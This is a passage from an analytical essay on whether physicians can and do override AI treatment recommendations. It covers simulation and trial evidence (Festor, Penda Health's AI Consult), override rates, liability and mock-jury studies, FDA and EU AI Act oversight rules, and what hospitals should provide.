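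Physicians in other countries objected that the program reflected American practice. This could be a good reason to reject its advice if a drug was unavailable or if local patients differed from those in New York, but the objection could also reflect loyalty to local habits. Researchers mostly compared the program's choices with those of local specialists. As with MYCIN, these comparisons could not show which choices were right.

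### Stopping an unsafe dose

Festor's simulation is a better test of whether physicians can stop dangerous advice, because the researchers made some of it clearly dangerous. In this mannequin experiment, described earlier, physicians looked at the screen more when the advice was unsafe. Only 19 of the 38 physicians provided usable eye-tracking data, but all 38 gave answers about treatment.

In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, each physician treated six patients with sepsis and received safe advice for four of them and unsafe advice, meaning an extreme overdose or underdose, for two. Other doctors who tried the cases beforehand agreed with 93% of the safe and unsafe labels. After seeing the recommendation, physicians also said whether they would stop it if a machine were about to give the dose automatically, which separated advice they merely disagreed with from advice they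 thought dangerous.

| | Safe advice | Unsafe advice |
|---|---|---|
| Would stop the recommendation | 29% | 83% |
| Wanted a senior or second opinion | 36% | 57% |
| Would stop it or wanted another opinion | Not reported | 92% |

According to the paper's abstract, physicians rejected 92% of unsafe recommendations and 29% of safe ones. Only the first figure includes requests for help, so 83% against 29% is the fairer comparison. Festor and colleagues argue that a senior colleague, if asked, would most likely have rejected the unsafe dose. But physicians had wanted another opinion in 40% of cases before they saw any advice, so some may have asked for help without spotting an error.

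Junior physicians wanted help far more often than senior ones (70% of cases, compared with 28%). They stopped slightly fewer unsafe recommendations outright (79%, compared with 83%), though this difference could be due to chance. If requests for help are also counted, the figures are 94% for juniors and 91% for seniors. Juniors can be as safe as this suggests only if a senior is available, including at night.

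Physicians who stopped a recommendation could still be influenced by it. Vasopressor doses moved by an average of 0.08 micrograms per kilogram per minute after unsafe advice and by 0.01 after safe advice. The unsafe doses were further from what physicians would normally give, so moving even a small part of the way towards one could mean a large change in dose. The physicians most influenced by unsafe advice tended to be those who asked for help.

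In one of the two unsafe cases, the experimenter playing the nurse tried three times to change the physician's mind, using a script about the technology's benefits and limitations and the legal position. Thirty-six of the 38 physicians kept to their decision. The other two, both junior, had intended to stop the unsafe recommendation but then let it through. Festor and colleagues think a short briefing on the points the nurse raised might have prevented this. On a real ward, a nurse who has worked with a junior doctor for months might be more persuasive than an experimenter playing one, but might also be the one who questions the dose.

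Physicians had no time pressure and knew that nobody had tested the program prospectively on patients, which may have made them more careful. Extreme doses are also easier to notice than moderately wrong ones. Physicians did not stop 17% of the unsafe recommendations, and this share would therefore probably be higher for subtler errors on a busy ward.

### Reading an override rate

If unsafe advice were rare, most of the recommendations that physicians stopped would be safe, even if the physicians were as good at catching errors as those in Festor's study. Suppose that 50 of a program's 1,000 recommendations are unsafe. Physicians who stop 83% of those and 29% of the rest will stop about 42 unsafe recommendations and 276 safe ones. How much the unnecessary refusals matter depends on what the physicians gave instead, since a patient may do equally well on several doses.

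Hospitals often have only the override rate, the share of alerts or recommendations that physicians do not follow. A high rate may mean that clinicians have stopped paying attention because so many alerts are irrelevant, which is known as alert fatigue, or that they read every alert and rejected the irrelevant ones.

| | Ward A | Ward B |
|---|---|---|
| Important alerts followed | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
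| Unimportant alerts followed | 0 of 90 | 9 of 90 |
| Override rate | 90% | 90% |

Physicians on ward A have excellent judgement, while those on ward B do no better than if they chose at random. Someone would have to examine both the alerts and the patients to tell which ward is which.

Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, had to interpret a similar figure for an LLM adviser called AI Consult. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. Clinical officers, who have three years of training and a supervised year instead of a medical degree, provide most of the care. When a clinician finishes an entry in the patient's record, such as the diagnosis or the medications, GPT-4o reviews the record so far. A green tick means no concerns. A yellow bell offers advice that the clinician can open or ignore. A red warning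 covers the screen until it is acknowledged by the clinician, who can then continue without changing anything.

Penda tracked the share of visits "left in red", meaning that the last review of at least one part of the record was still red. Its managers recognised that a high share could mean that clinicians never saw the alerts, saw them but didn't read them, or read them and chose not to act, each of which would need a different response.

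They also had a baseline, which hospitals rarely have, because the software ran silently for clinicians without access and recorded the alerts it would have shown. At first, both groups left 35% to 40% of visits in red, so showing the alerts was making little difference. Penda then made the software faster, had respected colleagues coach the others, and told each clinician how their rate compared with their peers'. The share left in red fell to 20% among clinicians with access and stayed at 40% among the rest.

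A visit left in red was not necessarily a mistake. Independent physicians checked a sample of visits for treatment errors without knowing which clinicians had used AI Consult.

| Last AI Consult response on treatment | Visits with a treatment error |
|---|---|
| Red | 68.1% |
| Yellow | 54.0% |
| Green | 33.6% |

The colours were informative, but the physicians found no significant treatment error in nearly a third of the visits left in red. They did find such an error in a third of the green visits, where the clinician had no warning to reject. The physicians often disagreed with each other about what was an error (kappa 0.22). Ranking clinicians by how rarely they leave a visit in red therefore encourages them to act on good alerts, but also on some they would be right to dismiss.

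Clinicians with AI Consult made 13% fewer treatment errors overall (95% confidence interval 7% to 18%). In the first month, before the coaching, the reduction was 4% and could have been due to chance. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

### Dismissed alerts in the Kenyan trial

The 2026 Kenyan trial that Gupta cites tested AI Consult more rigorously. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomised 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without it. Officers who had the tool could accept, modify or disregard its advice, and the researchers added no incentive to follow it.

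Six Kenyan family physicians then reviewed 1,000 red alerts. They rated 92% of the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians had followed it fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel considered the clinician's decision justified in 284 cases and unjustified in 716.

The 716 unjustified decisions could include cases in which a clinician wrongly followed bad advice. Even if all 195 clinicians who followed the advice fully were wrong to do so, 521 of the 805 amendments and rejections, or 65%, were unjustified. If all 195 were right, the share is 89%. The panel therefore thought that most amendments and rejections of these serious alerts were mistakes, which is strong evidence of under-reliance.

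The panel may have been too harsh. It presumably had to judge from the records, and a clinician who skipped a recommended test because the patient couldn't pay for it may not have written that down. The finding also covers only red alerts, and clinicians may have had better reasons to disagree with everyday advice.

Reviewers can also differ over how much of the advice is harmful. Penda's staff checked 100 outputs from an earlier version of the tool and found none unsafe. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026), an outside panel reviewed 1,469 records from the clinics in 2024 and found actively harmful advice in 7.8%. At that rate, Penda's check should have found about eight cases. The two groups probably had different standards, so the same override could count as a mistake in one review and good judgement in the other.

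In the trial, the panel reviewed 2,000 records and rated the quality of care higher when clinicians had access to AI Consult. The odds of an appropriate diagnosis were 1.74 times as high with access (95% confidence interval 1.28 to 2.36), and the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 1.71 times as high (1.25 to 2.34). Some of this improvement may reflect better-written notes rather than better care, because clinicians could copy the LLM's suggestions into their notes.

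AI Consult did not significantly reduce treatment failure, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care, or suffering harm within 14 days. Treatment failed in 2.2% of the 4,693 patients whose clinicians had AI Consult and 2.0% of the 4,654 whose clinicians did not. The two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. At one, 1,088 patients saw a clinician with AI Consult and 401 saw one without, while at another the numbers were 90 and 585. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI Consult, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher.

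The trial had enough patients to detect a halving of treatment failure but not a modest reduction. Most patients in both groups did well within two weeks, which left few failures for better advice to prevent. Agweyu and colleagues also suggest that clinicians' uneven use of the advice may have weakened its effect. To find out how much, researchers would need to know why clinicians dismissed it. The software could include a field for the reason when a clinician leaves a red alert unresolved, perhaps with a choice between "patient declined", "not available here" and "I disagree". Filling it in would take a few seconds and help a reviewer distinguish a patient's refusal from a clinician's mistake.

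## Who answers for an override

When a clinician types "I disagree" beside a red alert, the note helps a reviewer understand her decision, but a patient's lawyer could use it against her. She may therefore decide whether to override an alert partly based on what she expects to happen afterward.

### Authority, responsibility and liability

Authority to refuse is the power to depart from the system's recommendation without getting permission first. A physician is responsible for a decision if she is the one who should explain it and deserves blame if she made it carelessly. Legal liability is a court-enforceable obligation to compensate someone for harm.

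Authority, blame and legal liability do not always go together. A junior doctor who needs a senior's approval for every departure from a dosing program has little authority, even though her name is on the order. A physician who accepts a tenfold overdose without reading it deserves blame even if the pharmacist stops it, but she is not liable for an injury that never happened. A hospital may have to pay for an employee's mistake even if its managers did nothing wrong.

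Most lawsuits over medical mistakes allege negligence. The patient has to show that the physician owed him a duty of care, that she breached it by failing to act as a reasonably careful physician would have, and that the breach harmed him. A bad outcome alone does not prove negligence, whether she followed the AI's recommendation or overrode it.

### Responsibility without the means to check

Hospitals often state that the physician remains responsible for every decision she makes with AI. The argument that this can be unfair runs as follows:

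1. It is fair to blame someone for missing an error only if she had a reasonable chance of catching it.
2. To catch an error in a recommendation, a physician needs time to check it, information about the patient and the system, and the power to refuse.
3. Hospitals and developers largely control all three.
4. For some recommendations, they do not provide them.
5. Therefore it is unfair to blame her for missing the errors in those recommendations.

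The physician in the invented clinic had 60 recommendations a day and time to check ten. If a policy makes her responsible for all 60, she takes the blame for skipping checks that nobody in her position could have made. It is still fair to hold her responsible for which ten she chose. If she spent the time on vitamin doses and accepted the insulin doses unread, her colleagues would be right to criticise her.

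One reply is that she chose to sign an order she had not checked, because she could have seen fewer patients or stopped using the program. This is a good reply if the hospital would have let her do either. If it would have disciplined her for seeing 15 patients instead of 20, the choice was mostly the hospital's. Even then, she has a duty to tell the hospital that she can't do the checks. If the managers know this and change nothing, they bear most of the responsibility for what she misses.

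Physicians have long relied on test results they cannot check, such as potassium levels. If a false potassium result looks normal, the laboratory answers for the error, not the physician. This comparison supports giving similar duties to the developers and hospitals that provide AI recommendations. Developers would answer for testing the program and disclosing its known faults. Hospitals would answer for choosing it, trying it on their own patients and giving physicians enough time to review its recommendations.

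Sharing these duties also carries a risk. Liu and Wu, in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, describe a "responsibility gap", in which the complexity of AI makes it hard to hold anyone accountable, and a diffusion of responsibility, in which people take less care because others are involved. After an injury, the physician, the hospital and the developer could each blame the other two. But one party's fault does not reduce another's. If the developer hid a defect and the physician also ignored an allergy in the chart, both are to blame.

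| What went wrong | Who should mainly answer |
|---|---|
| The developer knew that the program overdosed thin patients and told nobody | Developer |
| The hospital used a program for outpatients on its wards | Hospital |
| The physician had 40 seconds for each recommendation | Hospital, unless she chose badly what to check |
| The chart recorded an allergy and she had time to look, but didn't | Physician |
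| The advice was sound and the patient was unlucky | Nobody |

This is a proposal about fairness. A court may divide the blame differently.

### The American exemption for advice a physician can review

Under American law, whether the government regulates decision-support software depends partly on whether physicians can check its advice. Since 2016, the U.S. Code has excluded some of this software from the definition of a medical device if one of its purposes is to enable a professional to "independently review the basis for such recommendations", so that she does not rely primarily on them.

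The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has to apply it. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance issued on 29 January to replace a version from 6 January, sets out four criteria. Software escapes regulation as a device only if it meets all of them:

1. It does not analyse a medical image, or a signal or pattern such as a heart tracing or continuous glucose readings.
2. It uses medical information, such as a diagnosis, a single laboratory result or a guideline.
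3. It supports a health professional or gives her recommendations, without replacing or directing her judgement.
4. It enables her to review the basis of the recommendations independently.

Software that turns a patient's scans into a radiotherapy plan fails the first three criteria, so it is a medical device even though a physician reviews every plan.

The FDA illustrates the fourth criterion with two programs that rank approved treatments by their results in clinical studies. The program for cancer drugs is not a device, because it gives the physician the full study reports, identifies the studies that best match her patient and shows the drugs' official warnings. The depression program leaves these out, so it is a device. A developer can therefore avoid regulation by showing more of the evidence. The FDA also recommends that programs flag missing or unexpected inputs and put the most relevant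 information first, which is roughly what the physician needed for the 84-year-old's blood thinner.

But the criterion concerns what a physician could review, so a program could meet it even if most of its users never open the studies. Physicians often fail to catch errors even with an explanation in front of them. The FDA says only that developers may need to do usability testing "in some cases".

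The January revision also changed how the FDA treats software that gives a single recommendation. The FDA reads the third criterion as covering lists of options, ranked or not, so a program that names one treatment fails it. But under the new policy, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is "clinically appropriate" and the program meets the other criteria. One of its examples is software that recommends a particular antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics.

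The law firm Arnold & Porter points out in *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) that the FDA does not define "clinically appropriate". The National Law Review adds that the FDA does not explain how it will judge whether a recommendation is the only appropriate one. Developers will probably make that judgement first. If they get it wrong, the physician sees only one drug, recommended by a program that no regulator has reviewed. The blood thinner recommendation would not seem to qualify as the only appropriate one, since reasonable physicians could choose either the full or the reduced dose.

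Software for urgent decisions stays under FDA oversight. The FDA says it fails the fourth criterion because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis of the advice, and notes that automation bias increases when there is no time to consider other information. A program that predicts the general risk of a heart attack or stroke may qualify for the lenient policy, but one that predicts the risk for the next 24 hours does not. A sepsis alarm also counts as a device. According to another law firm's summary, Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the FDA moved this limit from the third criterion to the fourth without changing its overall approach, and has still not explained which decisions count as time-critical.

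The FDA's test depends on how urgent the decision is, not how busy the physician is. A routine prescription isn't time-critical, so software that recommends one can be exempt. Yet a physician with 40 seconds for that prescription has no more chance to review the evidence than one treating sepsis. In its examples of exempt software, the FDA expects the professional to have "sufficient time and training".

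The statute lets the government bring exempt software back under regulation if it finds the software reasonably likely to have serious health consequences. In deciding, it must consider whether professionals have a "reasonable opportunity" to review the advice. The process requires a formal finding, at least 30 days of public comment and a final order, so it is unlikely to help in an ordinary busy clinic.

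The exemption does not settle who is liable, but it makes the physician's check more important because the FDA has not assessed the program before she uses it. The rules for LLMs may change, since the FDA (2026) asked in an August discussion paper how it should assess and monitor medical devices that use generative AI.

### Human oversight in the European Union

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on the makers and users of "high-risk" systems. Article 14, quoted by Mishcon de Reya, requires makers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret their output correctly, and disregard, override or reverse it. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) explains that overseers should also be able to halt the system, for example with a stop button. Article 26 requires organisations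 that use such a system, including hospitals, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

These articles put much of the argument about fairness into law. But they don't specify how many minutes a physician should have, and the trained physicians in Pakistan showed that people can be aware of automation bias and still fail to resist it. *EU AI Act human oversight*, a guide on an independent website, gives practical signs that an override does not work: staff have to ask someone higher up, or the system keeps no record.

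In IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, a speaker named Walter warns that too many people treat human oversight as a "panacea". Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, has proposed moving the burden to institutions. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight* says that under his proposal an institution would have to justify and evaluate a system, and the plan would need democratic review and approval. A hospital, for example, could have to show that its physicians catch enough of a program's errors before relying on them to do so.

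The Act covers medical AI mainly through device law. An AI system is high-risk if it is a medical device or a safety component of one, and if an outside body has to assess it before sale. That includes most software intended to inform treatment decisions. It probably doesn't include a general chatbot that a physician consults on her own initiative, if the developer never intended it for medical use. Systems for emergency triage are high-risk under a separate list of uses.

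The duties do not apply yet because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act and entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them. FEDIL, the Luxembourg business federation, gives the old and new dates.

| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone uses on the Act's list, such as emergency triage | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

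The rules for medical devices may change again. The amendment moves industrial machinery out of the full high-risk regime and under its own sector's rules, but it keeps medical devices in. Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026) reports that a pending revision of EU device law would make the device rules the main framework for medical devices too. Until August 2028 at the earliest, a European hospital that wants these protections for its dosing program will have to write them into its contracts and policies.

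### What mock jurors decide

Researchers have used hypothetical lawsuits to test how people judge physicians who disagree with AI. In a 2026 study of diagnosis in *Nature Health*, 282 participants considered a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed that AI had flagged. Nearly 75% found a breach of duty when the radiologist had read the scan once, compared with 53% when the radiologist had read it twice.

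If the two groups were about equal in size, a rough 95% confidence interval for the difference is 11 to 33 points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The radiologist missed the same bleed in both cases, so participants seem to have treated the second reading as evidence of care. A hospital might therefore require two readings to protect itself in court, whether or not the second one catches more bleeds. Even with two readings, more than half of participants found a breach.

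The closest experiment on treatment is *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), by Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer. They gave each of 2,000 American adults one of four stories in which an AI system recommended either standard or non-standard care, the physician accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient came to harm. When the AI recommended standard care, participants judged the physician less harshly for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. Rejecting a recommendation for non-standard care gave the physician no similar protection.

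A physician who rejects standard advice does two things at once: she gives unusual care and she disagrees with the machine. Let s be the protection she gets from giving standard care and f the protection from following the AI. If the two simply add up, then

benefit of accepting standard advice = s + f,

benefit of rejecting non-standard advice = s − f.

Only the first benefit was clear, as we would expect if s and f are about the same size. Participants apparently gave physicians credit for agreeing with the AI as well as for giving standard care. The result also suggests that a physician who follows an AI's unusual advice may have less to fear from a jury than she thinks.

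Credit for agreement can work against the patient. Suppose that a patient has a 5% risk of serious harm if the physician follows the program and 4% if she overrides it. After such an injury, a jury would find against her 40% of the time if she had followed the program and 60% if she had overridden it. If every injured patient sued, her risk of losing a case would be

0.05 × 0.40 = 2.0% if she follows, and 0.04 × 0.60 = 2.4% if she overrides.

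Overriding the recommendation is better for the patient but riskier for the physician. It would be safer for the physician than accepting only if it cut the patient's risk below about 3.3%. The hospital can add to the pressure to accept by requiring approval only for overrides, or by ranking physicians on how many alerts they leave unresolved.

The mock-jury experiments are useful evidence of how ordinary people assign blame, which may well influence physicians who fear a lawsuit, but they do not show what the law requires. Mock jurors typically read a short summary, whereas real jurors hear expert witnesses on the standard of care, receive a judge's instructions and have to reach a decision together. Many real claims settle before trial, and even a real verdict does not bind other courts. Case law comes from judges' decisions, especially on appeal, and there appear to be few, if any, appeal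 decisions about a physician who overrode AI treatment advice.

### Telling physicians who is responsible

In a 2026 trial, Liu and Wu tested whether the allocation of responsibility changes how well physicians use AI. For each of ten written cases, 96 Chinese physicians gave a diagnosis, saw advice from ChatGPT, and could revise their answer if the two differed. Before starting, three of the four groups read a statement about how physicians and the AI's developers shared responsibility. Physicians in the "dynamic" group saw reminders of accountability when they and the AI disagreed.

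| Group (24 physicians each) | Correct final diagnoses | Difference from control (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 59.2% | |
| Full responsibility on the physician | 59.6% | 0.4 points (−8.9 to 9.8) |
| Equal responsibility | 49.6% | −9.6 points (−19.9 to 0.7) |
| Dynamic responsibility | 71.7% | 12.5 points (4.3 to 20.7) |

Liu and Wu take the second row as evidence against the traditional "captain of the ship" doctrine, which holds the physician responsible for everything. But physicians in the control group probably assumed they were fully responsible, since that is the usual arrangement, so telling the others that they were may have changed nothing. The interval is also wide enough to include a moderate benefit or harm.

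The dynamic result is promising because it suggests that a reminder helps most when there is a disagreement to resolve. But it isn't clear that the physicians became better at rejecting wrong advice. Both the dynamic and the equal groups agreed with the AI more and changed their answers more than the control group, yet one group's accuracy rose and the other's may have fallen. To explain this, Liu and Wu would need to separate the cases where ChatGPT was right from those where it was wrong.

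They also report that the dynamic group's confidence closely matched its accuracy, with an average gap of 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. They define the gap for each case as the difference between confidence and a score of 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one. The physicians were wrong 28% of the time, so the gap could average 0.04 only if they had almost no confidence in their wrong answers. That is hard to believe, since they chose to submit those diagnoses. The figure may come from a different calculation, and it deserves little weight.

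Nobody in the trial could be sued or fired for their decisions, so it tested the effect of telling physicians they are responsible more than the effect of holding them responsible. Liu and Wu also acknowledge that physicians might eventually ignore the reminders.

### A doctor who can overrule

Patients seem to care a great deal that doctors can override AI. In the West Health–Gallup surveys that HealthDay reported in November 2026, 56% of 5,330 American adults were comfortable with AI making diagnosis or treatment decisions as long as their doctor could change or override them. Only 9% wanted AI to make medical decisions without a doctor's review. For medication decisions, 49% were comfortable if a doctor could override the AI, and 11% were comfortable if no doctor took part.

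Doctors may underestimate this acceptance. Only 36% thought most of their patients would be comfortable with AI decisions that a doctor could overrule. The 20-point gap HealthDay describes between patients and doctors means little, because it compares a share of patients with a share of doctors guessing about patients.

Many patients would accept AI decisions because a doctor can overrule them, but only 20% of the clinicians surveyed had formal training in AI. The question was also only about whether the doctor can overrule the AI. A doctor with no time to look at the decision can still do so in theory, which is probably not what patients had in mind.

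### What a hospital has to provide

Physicians need a way to reject recommendations that works during an ordinary shift. The override button should be on the same screen as the recommendation, take no longer to use than the accept button, and not require a manager's permission. A junior doctor who is unsure needs to be able to reach a senior colleague, including at night. Someone on duty should also have the authority to switch the program off for a group of patients when staff discover a fault.

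The hospital should keep a short record of the recommendation, the version of the program, the treatment given and the reason for any difference. A note such as "Kidney result six weeks old, reduced dose until repeat test" is enough. Recording the 12 daily disagreements in the invented clinic would take three minutes, at 15 seconds each. For the riskiest treatments, physicians should give a reason whether they accept or refuse, so that agreeing is not the easier option. The record can protect a physician by showing what she knew at the time. But she will write guardedly if she expects a lawyer to read it, so the hospital should tell her in advance who can see it.

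She also needs protection from reprisal. A hospital should not discipline her, cut her pay or give her worse shifts for an override she made in good faith and for a stated reason, even if the patient did badly. It should not set targets for how often physicians accept the AI's advice. The same protection should cover a physician who reports that she has no time to check that advice. A physician who rejects advice without reading it should still have to explain herself.

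Somebody has to review a sample of accepted and rejected recommendations and be able to act on the findings. If the hospital knows physicians have no time to check some kinds of advice, it should list those kinds, test the program on them itself and answer for the errors. If ten physicians in a month override a dose because the kidney results are out of date, the hospital has a problem with its data that no individual physician can fix. If it does nothing and an eleventh physician accepts the wrong dose, the hospital should answer for that too.
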